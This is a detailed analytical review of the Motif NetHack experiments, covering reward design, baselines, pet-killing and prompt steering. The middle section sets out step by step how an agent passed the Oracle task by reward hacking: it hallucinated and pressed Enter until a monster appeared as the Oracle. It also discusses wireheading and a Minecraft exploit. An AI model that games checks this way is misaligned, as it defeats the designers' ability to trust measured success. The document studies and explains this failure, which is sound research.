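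Near the top of the dungeon, a crude measure of which messages relate to monsters, gold and stairs does almost as well as Llama's reasoning. But the measure adds up word vectors, which loses most of the meaning of a sentence. Zheng and colleagues showed this by giving it two opposite goals, to collect gold without killing monsters and to kill monsters without collecting gold. The two resulting agents behaved almost identically. A language model can tell such goals apart, so its advantage should be greater when the designer wants something more specific than general progress.

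In 2023, larger Llama 2 annotators led to better agents. Klissarov and colleagues took this as a sign that Motif would benefit from more capable models, though size made no significant difference in the later rerun with Llama 3.1. By the estimates in Klissarov and colleagues' code, labelling 100,000 pairs takes about 32 GPU-hours with the smallest model, 40 with the middle one and 72 with the largest, so a tenfold increase in parameters only slightly more than doubles the GPU time.

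The largest model's advantage on the Oracle task is harder to interpret because it comes from the version of the task that agents can pass by hallucinating. Better labels may have helped the agent survive long enough to learn to do this.

### How far the comparison holds

The changed key for eating is one of the ways these experiments differ from the standard NLE. Klissarov and colleagues built it into the environment, so presumably every agent had it, and the comparison between agents is fair in that sense. But food matters only to a hero who lives long enough to run out of it, so the change could help Motif's agents more than the score-trained ones if the intrinsic reward encourages longer games. It also makes the scores harder to compare with those from earlier work.

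In the staircase tasks, intrinsic-only agents can keep playing after they reach the goal. The goal is no easier for them, because they still have to get down to level 3 or 4, but they play under different rules from the combined agents. Reaching level 3 ends the combined agent's game, while the intrinsic-only agent continues to collect reward. The gap between the two therefore reflects both the combined agent's added reward and its earlier ending, and the experiments can't separate these effects.

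The phrase "intrinsic only" also needs a qualification, because the agents whose games supplied the messages were trained on the score, and Motif used a billion extra steps of play before its own agent started. A stricter comparison would have given the score-trained agent those steps as well.

The best evidence that the gains are real comes from Zheng and colleagues, who saw much the same pattern in 2024 with five seeds, a newer and smaller annotator, and agents that could also drink potions and cast spells. Agents trained only on the task's reward failed completely on the level-3, level-4 and Oracle tasks, while Motif made progress on all of them. Zheng and colleagues describe the score-trained agent as doing reasonably well on the score task, and they claim a significant advantage over this baseline only on the sparse tasks. The evidence for Motif is therefore stronger where the task's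 reward is rare. The replication isn't fully independent, because the two teams share two researchers, Mikael Henaff and Amy Zhang.

None of the five tasks measures how well an agent plays deep in the dungeon. Zheng and colleagues note that these tasks take place at the very start of the game, where an agent sees only a small fraction of all possible messages.

Later results suggest that Motif's gains fall off quickly on harder tasks. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate Motif agent for each of several such tasks, with a reward built from a written description of the task. The agents reached the Gnomish Mines, a side branch whose entrance lies between levels 2 and 4, in 9% of games, the Oracle's level, Delphi, in 2%, and Minetown, a settlement inside the mines, in none. An agent trained on a combination of the task's reward and the game score reached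 them in 3%, 0% and 0% of games. Motif still did better, but a single reward learned from messages was not enough to get an agent to most of these places.

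## How human-like the resulting play was

Because a score alone doesn't show how an agent plays, Klissarov and colleagues also compared their agents on monsters killed, experience levels gained, depth reached, gold collected and survival time. They adapted these measures from *NetHack is Hard to Hack* and *Learning About Progress From Experts* (Bruce, Anand and colleagues, 2023). They concluded that the agent trained only on Motif's reward plays more like a human player than the agent trained on the score.

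### Three styles of play

The score-trained agent rushes down the dungeon because it earns points for each new level and for the gold there. It gains little experience on the way, so it soon meets monsters it can't handle.

The intrinsic-only agent kills more monsters, gains more experience levels and lives longer. The combined agent fights better than the score-trained agent and uses that strength to go down the dungeon, where it collects more gold and scores higher. It doesn't live as long as the intrinsic-only agent.

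Klissarov and colleagues describe the intrinsic-only agent's behaviour as tailored for survival. The episodic count may partly explain this. The message "You descend the stairs." brings little reward after its first appearance in a game, while the first kill of each new kind of monster brings the full reward. After the first staircase or two, the agent may therefore gain more from fighting than from going down, although deeper levels bring new monsters. Klissarov and colleagues don't report these measures for the control agent that received a reward of 1 for every message, so it is hard to separate the annotator's influence from the count's.

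Training on the score doesn't always produce an agent that dives. Some NetHack Challenge entries stayed on the top levels. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* reports that many score-maximising agents do the same, because monsters keep appearing on every level and each kill adds points. The dive may therefore depend on the agent and training set-up as well as the score.

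### Killing the pet

The largest difference Klissarov and colleagues report is in how often the agents killed the hero's pet. The score-trained agent did so 99.4% (± 0.63) of the time, and the intrinsic-only agent 33.4% (± 25.14).

An agent that kills its pet earns points for the kill and stops the pet from killing monsters that would have earned the agent points. The pet starts the game near the agent, so it is one of the first sources of points the agent can find. Klissarov and colleagues argue that most people wouldn't kill their pet unless the game forced them to.

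NetHack also penalizes killing a pet. The game keeps an alignment record, separate from the score, that tracks how well the hero's conduct suits the hero's god. According to NetHackWiki's *Alignment record*, killing a pet lowers this record by 15 points, three times the penalty for killing a peaceful creature without angering it first. The score-trained agent's reward doesn't include this penalty.

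The ± figures are presumably standard deviations over ten training runs, as in the main experiments. If so, almost all the score-trained agents behaved alike, while the intrinsic-only agents differed greatly. At least one intrinsic-only agent must have killed its pet more than half the time, because ten numbers between 0 and 50 can't have an average of 33.4 and a standard deviation of 25.14. The difference between the two averages is still reliable, because the gap is 66 percentage points and the standard error of the intrinsic-only average is about 8. But a single new agent trained only on Motif's reward might still often kill its pet.

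Klissarov and colleagues give no figure for the combined agent, whose reward includes the score and therefore both reasons to kill the pet.

### What the reward model ranks high and low

One possible explanation is that the reward model ranks harming pets very low, since the two messages about kicking pets are near the bottom of its ranking. Besides doors, stairs and small kills, the top of the ranking includes "With great effort you move the boulder.", a welcome to experience level 3 and a message about finding three gold pieces. The bottom includes a message about feeling weak and a prompt asking the hero to confirm an attack on a character named Sneem.

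However, "You swap places with your kitten." also ranks near the bottom, and it describes a harmless event that happens when the hero walks into the pet's square. In both kicking messages, the animal dodged, and "You miss it." ranks low too. The annotator may have disfavored the kicks because they failed, or because kittens have little to do with winning. The published lists don't include a message about a pet's death, so they don't show how the reward model scores killing a pet.

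The low rank of kicking the kitten has no effect on the agent, because the median cut leaves the kick unrewarded but not punished. The agent probably killed its pet less often because the score no longer gave it an incentive to, and because other events earned more. A pet that kills monsters may also help the hero live long enough to collect further rewards.

Killing the pet might even earn intrinsic reward, because "You kill the newt!" scores near the top and a network that reads messages letter by letter could give a similar sentence about a kitten a high score. That might explain why agents in some runs still killed the pet often. The experiment also lacks a baseline, such as the rate at which an untrained agent kills its pet, so it is unclear whether the intrinsic-only agents learned to spare the pet or just never learned to kill it.

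The annotator's preference for longer messages also affects the ranking. Some of this preference is reasonable, because NetHack often puts two events on one line, and a longer message may report more progress. But "You hit the black naga hatchling! The black naga hatchling bites!" ranks near the top, even though the player gets bitten as well as landing a hit. Length isn't the only factor, since "You kill the newt!" ranks high and one of the kicking messages ranks low despite having two sentences. Klissarov and colleagues didn't measure the bias. They could have tested it by giving the annotator a short and a long description of the same event.

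The bias could also encourage fighting. Each new combination of blows and bites on one line counts as a new message, so a long fight can produce many messages that each earn the full reward. If the reward model also overvalues long messages, the intrinsic-only agent's tendency to fight may come partly from the way NetHack prints its text.

### Rewards for events that lead to progress

"The door opens." is at the top of the published list, although opening a door is useful only because there is usually something behind it. A novelty bonus such as RND mainly rewards the agent for seeing the unfamiliar room, so the agent has to work out that opening the door led to it. Motif gives the reward as soon as the door opens. Klissarov and colleagues call this an anticipatory reward and note that, in a 2006 study, Thomaz and colleagues observed people giving similar rewards.

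Klissarov and colleagues argue that anticipatory rewards make credit assignment much easier and may explain Motif's strong results. This is plausible, especially on the harder staircase tasks. But the word-similarity reward that Zheng and colleagues tested nearly matched Motif without any reasoning about what a door might lead to, so the language model's anticipation may account for less of the gain than Klissarov and colleagues suggest.

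They compare Motif's reward to a value function, which gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from a state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;s_t = s\Bigr]$$

A state typically has a higher value with a door open than with it closed, because the agent can reach whatever is behind it. A good value function therefore solves much of the credit assignment problem.

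Motif's reward only partly resembles a value function. A value function depends on the whole state, so an open door is worth little to a hero who is about to die. Motif's reward depends only on the message and how often it has appeared. A value function also belongs to a particular policy, whereas the annotator judges messages as if a human were playing.

Researchers have long known how to add this kind of guidance without changing the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the added reward is the change in a potential $\Phi$, a number attached to each state:

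$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An estimate of the value function is a natural choice of potential. Over a game of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the game has ended, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the game started. Every way of playing gets the same total from the added reward, so the best policy for the original reward stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward of any other form can change the best policy in some environments.

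Motif's reward doesn't have this form. For example, suppose there is no discounting and the potential is 2 while a door is open and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that Motif's normalised reward for "The door opens." is 2 and that the message for closing the door falls below the median.

| Event | Potential-based reward | Motif's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The hero opens the door | +2 | +2 |
| The hero closes it | −2 | 0 |
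| The hero opens it again | +2 | +0.25 |
| The game ends with the door open | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 2.25 |

Under Motif, the agent keeps the reward for opening a door even if it never walks through, so opening more doors brings more reward, whether or not they lead anywhere.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, describes an agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles because it was rewarded for approaching its goal but not penalized for moving away. The episodic count keeps Motif's agents out of such loops, but it doesn't restore the guarantee of policy invariance.

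The guarantee applies to the best possible policy, and none of these agents plays anywhere near that well. It would also have preserved the score's faults. If the best way to maximise the score includes killing the pet, it would still include that after any potential-based addition. Motif's intrinsic-only agent could behave differently because it had a different goal.

### Comparison with human games

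Klissarov and colleagues base their case for human-like play on the behaviour measures, the pet result, the list of preferred messages and their own judgement of what people would do. They didn't compare their agents with recorded human games.

*Dungeons and Data*, which the Motif paper cites, contains recordings suitable for a comparison with human play. It covers about 1.5 million games that nearly 50,000 people played on a public server between 2009 and 2020, and includes each game's final score, the cause of death and the greatest depth the hero reached. A comparison would have needed some care, because human players can use every key and may consult outside guides, but selecting games by character would have removed one major difference.

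They would also have had to decide which humans to use. The median game in the collection ended after 3,766 turns with a score of 836, in the "Beginner" range, while the mean score was 127,218. Some players play to win and others for fun or discovery. Short, low-scoring games, which seem characteristic of the score-trained agent, are also typical of people.

Bruce and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with different agents. They trained a network on games by ten of the server's best players to estimate how much progress a player had made between two screens. They then applied it to the first 500 steps of games by their agents, by the experts and by people they had asked to play the same tasks. The agents pursued progress much more aggressively than either group of people. The researchers also found that the agents played relatively recklessly and the humans much more carefully.

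This somewhat supports the idea that caution is human-like, and therefore Klissarov and colleagues' reading of the intrinsic-only agent. But nobody knows where Motif's agents would fall on the same curves. According to ICLR Blogposts, BALROG, a later benchmark, also uses human records, to estimate how often human players at an agent's experience level and dungeon floor went on to win. That measures how promising a position is, and an agent could reach a promising position without playing like a person.

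The number of monsters killed is a particularly doubtful sign of human-like play. ICLR Blogposts describes a common human strategy of killing as few monsters as possible, which keeps the hero's experience level low and makes dangerous monsters less likely to appear later. A beginner who needs a stronger hero to survive the early levels may well do the opposite. The intrinsic-only agent's many kills could therefore make it more like some human players and less like others.

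## How the agent passed the Oracle task by hallucinating

The combined agent passed the Oracle task in about 30% of games. Klissarov and colleagues found that it had learned to make its hero hallucinate and then stay beside a monster until the monster looked like the Oracle.

### The trick, step by step

D'Oro, one of Motif's two lead authors, lists the steps in the LessWrong forum post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*. The agent first runs in circles on the first level, staying alive for thousands of steps. Eventually a yellow mold appears, a fungus that NetHack draws as the letter F. The agent kills it and immediately eats the corpse, which makes the hero hallucinate. The word "Hallu" then appears at the bottom of the screen, and NetHack draws every monster as a randomly chosen creature, such as a yeti.

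The agent normally attacks monsters that come near, but while hallucinating it lets one approach and stands next to it without fighting. The monster's appearance keeps changing, and the task counts as solved if it looks like the Oracle before the hallucination wears off. An attack could kill the only thing on the screen that might come to look like the Oracle.

The trick works because the NLE checks for success using the map as the player sees it, regardless of what is really there. NetHack has a separate internal number for everything it can draw on the map, including the Oracle. According to D'Oro, the task is complete when the Oracle's symbol appears in a cell near the agent's. Hallucination makes nearby monsters look like other monsters, so the agent can pass when one of them looks like the Oracle.

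The check also doesn't test the hero's depth. Requiring the hero to be on the fifth level or below would have blocked the trick. Facebook AI's *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* describes these tasks as "only proxy tasks" for measuring what current models could do. In 2020 almost no agent passed the Oracle task by any route, so the NLE's developers had little chance to notice the gap in the check.

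### The odds of seeing the Oracle

A reader of D'Oro's post, writing as quiet_NaN, doubted that this could work so often. NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster, so a hallucinated monster should look like the Oracle only about once in every 385 changes. After $n$ changes, the chance that she has appeared at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{385}\right)^n$$

which reaches 30% at about 137 changes. If the appearance changes once a turn, the hero has to spend 137 turns beside a monster without fighting back. quiet_NaN thought a beginning character wouldn't survive that unless the monster was the hero's own pet, and pets keep moving away. The hallucination lasts only about 200 turns, and the hero would spend some of them chasing the pet.

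quiet_NaN also wondered whether the check accepted any monster drawn as @, a letter that the Oracle shares with some 80 others. In that case an agent could simply stand beside a shopkeeper on the second or third level.

One of the paper's lead authors looked again at the agent's behaviour and the task's code, and replied that the check accepts only the Oracle. But the agent doesn't have to survive 137 turns, because pressing Enter changes the monster's hallucinated appearance without using game time. The agent can stand next to the monster without being attacked and press Enter until it looks like the Oracle.

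This corrects the paper's account, in which the agent has to avoid fighting and may still die. The NLE includes the Enter key so that agents can read the next message, and its developers discouraged wasted key presses with a penalty of 0.001 for each action that doesn't advance the game's clock. The Oracle should take 385 presses to appear on average, which would reduce the agent's reward of 50 by 0.385, far too little to make the trick unattractive.

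If most changes of appearance take no game time, bad luck can't explain why the agent fails in 70% of games, because about 890 key presses would give it a 90% chance of seeing the Oracle. More likely, the hero often dies during the wait or never meets a yellow mold. This explanation is a guess, since the lead author gave no counts of key presses or causes of failure.

quiet_NaN raised another problem, which is that hunger stops a player from staying on the first level indefinitely. A few corpses aren't enough to live on. The agent in these experiments had some help from the changed key for eating, so the trick might be harder to learn in the standard NLE.

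### The same task without the loophole

To test whether Motif could solve the task as intended, Klissarov and colleagues built a version called oracle-sober, in which the agent succeeds only if it stands by the Oracle while not hallucinating. The combined agent still succeeded, though less often than before, and the agent trained only on the intrinsic reward did slightly better than the baselines.

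This is better evidence of Motif's ability than the original 30%, since an agent that stays on the first level can no longer pass. But it is also less detailed, because Klissarov and colleagues plot the success rate without printing it and don't describe how these agents play. In the later MaestroMotif experiments, which used a different set-up, Motif agents hardly ever reached the Oracle's level.

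Klissarov and colleagues expect a better prompt to help. The dungeon splits into two branches and the Oracle is in only one, so hints that favour that branch could keep the agent from exploring the other. Their default prompt mentions neither the Oracle nor the branches.

### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call the general problem misalignment by composition, which they define as misaligned behaviour that emerges when an agent optimises a combination of rewards, even though optimising each reward alone leads to aligned behaviour. "Aligned" here means roughly that the agent plays as its designers, or an ordinary human player, would want.

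D'Oro supports the idea by comparing agents trained on each reward alone with the combined agent. The oracle-sober results add two more cases:

| Reward | Does a hallucinated Oracle count? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Yes | Learns nothing |
| Intrinsic reward only | Yes | Plays carefully, never finds the Oracle |
| Both | Yes | About 30% success, by hallucinating |
| Intrinsic reward only | No | Slightly better than the baselines |
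| Both | No | Succeeds, but less often |

Two harmless rewards really can add up to a harmful one. Suppose an agent can play in three ways, and two invented rewards pay as follows:

| Way of playing | First reward | Second reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting carefully | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Exploring the level | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Something harmful | 6 | 6 | 12 |

An agent trained on the first reward learns to fight carefully, and an agent trained on the second learns to explore. Only the sum of the two rewards favours the harmful behaviour, so a developer who tested them separately would find nothing wrong. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that chatbots could have this problem, and D'Oro points out that developers often train chatbots on several rewards that may conflict.

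One of the two rewards in the Oracle case was faulty from the start, so the case doesn't have this structure. The task gives a reward of 50 for standing next to the Oracle's symbol, whether or not the Oracle is there. An agent trained on that reward alone has every incentive to use the trick, and behaves harmlessly only because it never finds a way to earn the reward and so learns nothing. D'Oro partly concedes this by describing the aligned behaviour of the separate agents as "either an incompetent or a competent one".

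A weighted sum with positive weights can favor the trick over the real journey only if at least one of its parts does. Here the task reward favors the trick, at least for an agent of this skill. Both routes earn the same task reward, but the lower success rate on oracle-sober suggests that the agent completes the real journey less often.

The intrinsic reward is too small to affect this choice much. With the weights used on this task, a 30% chance of success is worth as much, before discounting, as 750 first-time messages with a normalised reward of 2. Even potential-based shaping, which leaves a task's best policy unchanged, would not have prevented this, because the trick already earned the task's own reward.

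*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes another way that rewards go wrong, which is that they often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Motif's intrinsic reward fits that description well, since the agent receives it for opening doors and finding daggers. But the combined agent failed by taking the easiest route it could find to the stated goal, not by collecting too many of these rewards, so the fault lies in how the task defines that goal.

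### What the intrinsic reward contributed

The task reward explains why the trick worked, but the agent trained on that reward alone never found it, and neither did agents that also received a novelty bonus. The intrinsic reward distilled from the language model's preferences must therefore have been important in finding it.

D'Oro attributes the discovery to more general ability. An agent that can survive for thousands of steps has many more chances to exploit the task than one that dies early. In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether the language model had suggested hallucinating. Another reader, who had spoken with D'Oro, answered that it hadn't. The design of Motif supports that answer, because Llama 2 had finished labelling before this agent started to play, and its prompt didn't include the Oracle task. The agent found the trick by trial and error during reinforcement learning.

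The published rankings suggest that the agent also received intrinsic reward for some of the individual steps. The messages the reward model ranks highest include "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" and several about killing small monsters. A similar message about a yellow mold's corpse would probably also score well. If so, the agent got a small reward for killing its first mold in a game and another for trying to eat it.

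Another message, "Everything looks SO boring now.", ranks near the bottom. NetHack prints it when a hallucination ends, so some of the agents in the recordings had hallucinated, although they were playing for score and had no reason to. Because of the median cut, the low rank didn't discourage the new agent.

Once the agent eats molds fairly often, it can complete the task by chance. Two billion steps at 5,000 steps a game is 400,000 games. If the hero hallucinated in only one game in a hundred, and a monster next to it changed its appearance ten times each time, that monster would look like the Oracle about 100 times in total. These rates are invented, but they show how PPO could get enough successes to learn from. The agent trained on the task reward alone plays even more games if its games are shorter, but it has no incentive to kill or eat molds.

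The intrinsic reward may also have encouraged hallucination directly. While the hero hallucinates, NetHack puts random monster names in its messages as well as random pictures on the map. The hero could therefore hit the same monster repeatedly, see a different name each time, and earn the full first-time reward for every such message that scored above the threshold. Klissarov and colleagues don't report how often the intrinsic-only agent hallucinated, which would show whether this mattered.

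If it did, the intrinsic reward also had a loophole, and the agent would have had two reasons to eat the mold. That would be closer to a composition problem than a capable agent exploiting a faulty check, though it still wouldn't be a case of two sound rewards producing bad behavior when combined.

The prompt also mattered. With a reworded prompt and the same faulty check, the combined agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. So the trick depended on the particular intrinsic reward as well as on the flaw in the check, and the reward probably did more than make the agent generally stronger.

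### How later work reads the case

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the hallucinating agent among 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their developers. It calls the behavior a familiar kind of reward hacking (earning reward in an effective but unintended way) by a much more competent agent than earlier ones, and attributes that competence to the language model's knowledge. Its account doesn't use the idea of composition. It gives the success rate as 40%, but the original Motif paper, which is the better source for the numbers, gives about 30%.

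They divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed and developers have to change it. In the second, the agent exploits a bug or omission in the environment, which developers have to repair. The Oracle trick fits the first kind better, because hallucination works as NetHack's programmers intended and Klissarov and colleagues prevented the trick in oracle-sober by changing the condition for success.

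Dharna and colleagues also retell a Minecraft case that needs only one task reward. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to imitate videos of human players, then trained it further with rewards for obtaining items. The agent discovered that if it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item would appear without being made. The agent was rewarded for obtaining the item even though it was useless.

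An agent that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games avoided this trap. The researchers thought this was because it was better at basic crafting, and real tools led to larger rewards later. More skill can therefore make an agent either more or less likely to use an exploit. The Oracle agent may have had just enough skill to survive on the first level, but not enough to reach the fifth reliably. A much stronger player might find the real Oracle sooner than a yellow mold.

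D'Oro also calls the trick wireheading, because the agent interferes with its own senses. The term usually refers to an agent that tampers directly with its reward signal. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, while Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, list it separately from misspecified rewards and from delusion boxes. A delusion box is an imaginary device that lets an agent replace what it observes with something more rewarding. Eating the yellow mold is closest to using a delusion box, because it leaves the reward code unchanged but alters the picture of the game that the code relies on.

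The choice of word matters less than the fix, which is to judge success by the game's true state. The NLE could have checked which monster was really there, since the game has to keep track of that.

The case for composition would be stronger if the trick depended on adding the two rewards together. To test this, one could train an agent on Motif's reward until it can survive for thousands of steps, then switch it to the task reward alone. If that agent also learned to hallucinate the Oracle, the faulty check and the agent's skill would be enough to explain the result. Klissarov and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

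## How the wording of the prompt changed the agents

The agent that hallucinated the Oracle learned from labels that Llama 2 gave under Motif's default prompt. Changing the prompt requires new labels, a new reward model and a new agent, but no new code. Klissarov and colleagues changed it several times to test how much the annotator needs to be told, whether one sentence can steer the agent towards a chosen style of play, and whether a paraphrase makes any difference.

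### The prompt and its replaceable sentence

Early in the prompt, the annotator is told to write what it knows about NetHack and name the game's goal. The next part is a slot for a single sentence, which Klissarov and colleagues call a modifier. The instructions after the slot, from the analysis of the messages to the final choice, are the same in every version. The researchers wrote four modifiers and left the slot empty for the zero-knowledge prompt.

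| Modifier | Agents to prefer | Agents never to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Those that maximise the score, with kills, gold and stairs as examples | None |
| Zero-knowledge | No sentence | No sentence |
| Gold | Those that maximise their gold | Those that raise the score in other ways, such as fighting, or that go down the dungeon |
| Stairs | Those that go down as far as possible | Those that maximise the score, for instance by fighting, or that collect any gold |
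| Combat | Those that fight, for instance by killing monsters | Those that collect any gold or go down the dungeon |

The modifiers describe agents, but the annotator sees only two messages and has to infer what kind of agent each one suggests. The final question is still about progress towards the goal, which Llama 2 described as going down through the dungeon to reach the amulet in both responses that Klissarov and colleagues print. With the gold or combat modifier, the annotator has to judge progress towards that goal while never preferring an agent that goes down. The prompt doesn't resolve this conflict, but the way the agents played suggests that Llama 2 mostly followed the modifier.

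Klissarov and colleagues published eight sets of labels with their code, out of 30 possible combinations of three annotator sizes, five choices for the slot and two versions of the template. All the steering labels come from the largest model and the original template, and the reworded template appears only with the default hints. Each experiment therefore changes one thing at a time, and nobody knows, for example, whether the steering would still work with a reworded template.

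### Adding one sentence of hints

The zero-knowledge prompt still identifies the game as NetHack and requires the annotator to describe it before judging anything. It omits only the playing hints, so the annotator has to supply its own standard of good play.

When Klissarov and colleagues tested Llama 2's knowledge of NetHack, its answer already included fighting or evading monsters, collecting useful items and solving puzzles, but not the score. The default modifier makes the score the aim, adds gold, and favours killing monsters over evading them.

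On the score task, an agent trained only on the intrinsic reward did well without hints in the prompt and significantly better with them. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that the language model can infer sensible goals in NetHack on its own, and that adding a sentence to the prompt is a quick way to give an agent more knowledge.

The first conclusion is well supported. The second is less certain, because the hints mention the score that the experiment measured. They may also have led the annotator to prefer gold to "useful items" that the agent can't use. A hint that didn't mention the score, such as a warning about old corpses, would have been a better test of whether the prompt can pass on knowledge of the game.

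### Steering the agent towards gold, stairs or combat

Klissarov and colleagues named the agents trained with the other three modifiers The Gold Collector, The Descender and The Monster Slayer. They compared each with an agent trained under the zero-knowledge prompt, using the measure its modifier was meant to raise, averaged over five seeds.

| Agent | Measure | Gain over the zero-knowledge prompt | 95% confidence interval |
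|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Gold collected | 106% | 64% to 157% |
| Descender | Dungeon level reached | 17% | 9% to 26% |
| Monster Slayer | Monsters killed | 150% | 140% to 161% |

In the blog post from Mila, Klissarov and colleagues call it surprisingly easy to steer the agent with such a small change to the prompt. All three intervals lie well above zero, so the steering clearly had an effect. But the gains would probably have been smaller on all three measures against an agent trained with the default prompt, which already favours gold, stairs and kills. The results are also given only as percentages, which don't show the absolute gains. If the zero-knowledge agent reached level 3 on average, for example, the Descender's gain would be about half a level.

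The paper's summary table gives only the first half of each modifier, such as "Prefer agents that go down the dungeon", and leaves out the prohibitions. Someone who read only the table would think a short positive instruction was enough. The Descender may have improved because its annotator started favouring stairs, stopped favouring fights and gold, or both. Training an agent on the positive half alone would have separated these effects.

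The prohibitions are also weaker than they sound, because the median cut means that a successful prohibition only stops the agent from earning reward for the forbidden event. The Monster Slayer, for example, loses no reward when it picks up gold. Klissarov and colleagues report only the target measure for each agent, so it is unclear whether the Gold Collector avoided fights. Zheng and colleagues later measured both gold and kills in a similar test with ONI.

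#### Which messages rose in the rankings

To find out what each modifier had changed, Klissarov and colleagues ranked the same messages under each steered reward model and under the zero-knowledge one, then listed the messages that rose most in rank. Ranks can be compared even if two reward models use different scales.

The paper's summary table labels these the "most preferred messages", which is misleading because they are the messages that climbed most in the ranking. A message already near the top can't climb much, which is probably why "You descend the stairs." is missing from the Descender's list and "You kill the newt!" from the Monster Slayer's, although both rank high under the default prompt.

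Five of the Gold Collector's ten messages report finding a few pieces of gold. Two more contain "You hear someone counting money.", which NetHack displays on some levels with a closed treasure vault. This message may be encouraging, but it doesn't give the hero any gold. The list also includes "In what direction?", which the game asks after commands such as opening or kicking a door, and "The door resists!", which means a stuck door hasn't opened. Klissarov and colleagues see the door messages as another case of anticipatory reward, since there may be gold behind the door.

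The Descender's list is harder to explain. It has the same two door messages, and "You find a hidden door." is also a plausible sign of progress towards the next staircase. But the list also includes messages about a tin, a whistle and a gnome's corpse, and two about the hero swapping places with a pet. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the annotator took the swaps as a sign of swift movement.

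Some of these have a simpler explanation. The stairs modifier discourages fighting and gold, and if messages about them fall, everything else moves up. The gold modifier also discourages fighting, which may be why the two lists share three messages. The Descender's list also includes "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." NetHack prints this at the start of a game played during a full moon, which the agent can't influence, so a higher reward for it can't teach the agent anything.

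The episodic count may help explain why the Descender gained so little. NetHack reports different amounts of gold in different messages, so finding 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 pieces earns five full rewards. Going down five staircases produces the same message each time, so the last four together earn less than a fifth of the reward for the first. New levels bring other new messages, but the annotator can't make the fifth staircase as attractive as the first, however strongly it prefers stairs. The Descender also has less reason to fight, so its hero may be too weak to survive for long on deeper levels.

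The Monster Slayer's ten messages are all about combat or its results. Three report that the hero hit or missed a monster, and two that it found a corpse. Four others report that a goblin, a giant rat, a grid bug or a jackal hurt the hero. The reward model had therefore learned to favor fighting, whether or not the hero was winning. This was enough to produce many more kills, since an agent that fights more will usually kill more. Klissarov and colleagues don't report how long these heroes lived.

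The tenth message is "Really attack the little dog?", a question that NetHack displays before it lets the player attack a pet. The agent would receive the reward for this message when the question appears, even if it then answered no. The modifier tells the annotator to prefer combat and makes no exception for pets. Klissarov and colleagues note that, under the default prompt, messages about attacking pets were among the lowest ranked. They don't report how often the Monster Slayer killed its pet, but the ranking shows that an agent can satisfy the instruction even when the labels miss much of what a person probably meant by it.

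MaestroMotif (Klissarov, Henaff et al., 2024) later built on this kind of steering by using a written description to define each skill's reward.

### A paraphrase of the same prompt

In the third experiment, Klissarov and colleagues kept the default hints but rewrote the text around them. They describe the new prompt as semantically very similar to the old one. Laid side by side, the two differ in these ways:

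| Part of the prompt | Default | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the two texts | Descriptions | Messages |
| First task | Analyse the semantics of each text | Summarise the meaning and "obvious effect" of each text |
| Evidence allowed | Information from the texts, which may be empty, and knowledge of NetHack | Factual information from the texts, and knowledge of NetHack |
| Uncertainty | Not mentioned | The annotator comments on it |
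| Position of the hints | Before the analysis | After the analysis, just before the answer |
| Final question | Which is likelier to make some progress towards the goal | Which is likelier to show improvement with respect to the goal |
| Answering "neither" | Always allowed | Allowed under high uncertainty |
| Answer format | Shown | Shown, with an order to comply |

Some of these changes affect only the wording, but others could change the annotator's answers. An annotator that looks for the obvious effect of "The door opens." may give less weight to what is behind the door. "Show improvement" could refer to something that has already happened, while "make some progress" fits an event that leads to something later. The reworded prompt also leaves unclear whether an annotator that is certain two messages are equally useless should answer "neither" or pick one. This could change the number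 of ties, which would change the reward model.

Moving the hints could also have an effect. The reworded prompt puts them after the instruction to analyse the messages, rather than before it. The annotator reads the whole prompt before it answers in both cases, but language models can be sensitive to the order of instructions. Klissarov and colleagues mention the changes concerning uncertainty, improvement and the word "message", but not this one.

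On the score task, performance did not differ significantly between the two prompts, whether the agents learned from both rewards or from the intrinsic reward alone. On the Oracle task, the agent that learned from both rewards with the default prompt learned to hallucinate the Oracle, so it had no need to go down the dungeon. With the reworded prompt, it learned to go down and look for her, as the task's designers intended.

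### How a few words could change what an agent learns

In Klissarov and colleagues' explanation, the prompt affects the annotator's preferences, the reward model learns from those preferences, and the agent's behaviour comes from training on the resulting reward. They don't publish a ranking for the reworded prompt, so it is unclear which messages made the difference, but an invented example shows how this could happen.

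Suppose the annotator compares a message about a yellow mold's corpse with ten messages of middling value. Under one prompt it chooses the corpse seven times, and under the other only four times. The Bradley-Terry model then fits best when the corpse scores

$$\ln\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.85 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ln\frac{4}{6} \approx -0.41$$

relative to the middling messages. If those messages are at the median, the corpse earns a reward in the first case and nothing in the second. Three changed labels out of ten have removed the agent's immediate incentive to eat molds.

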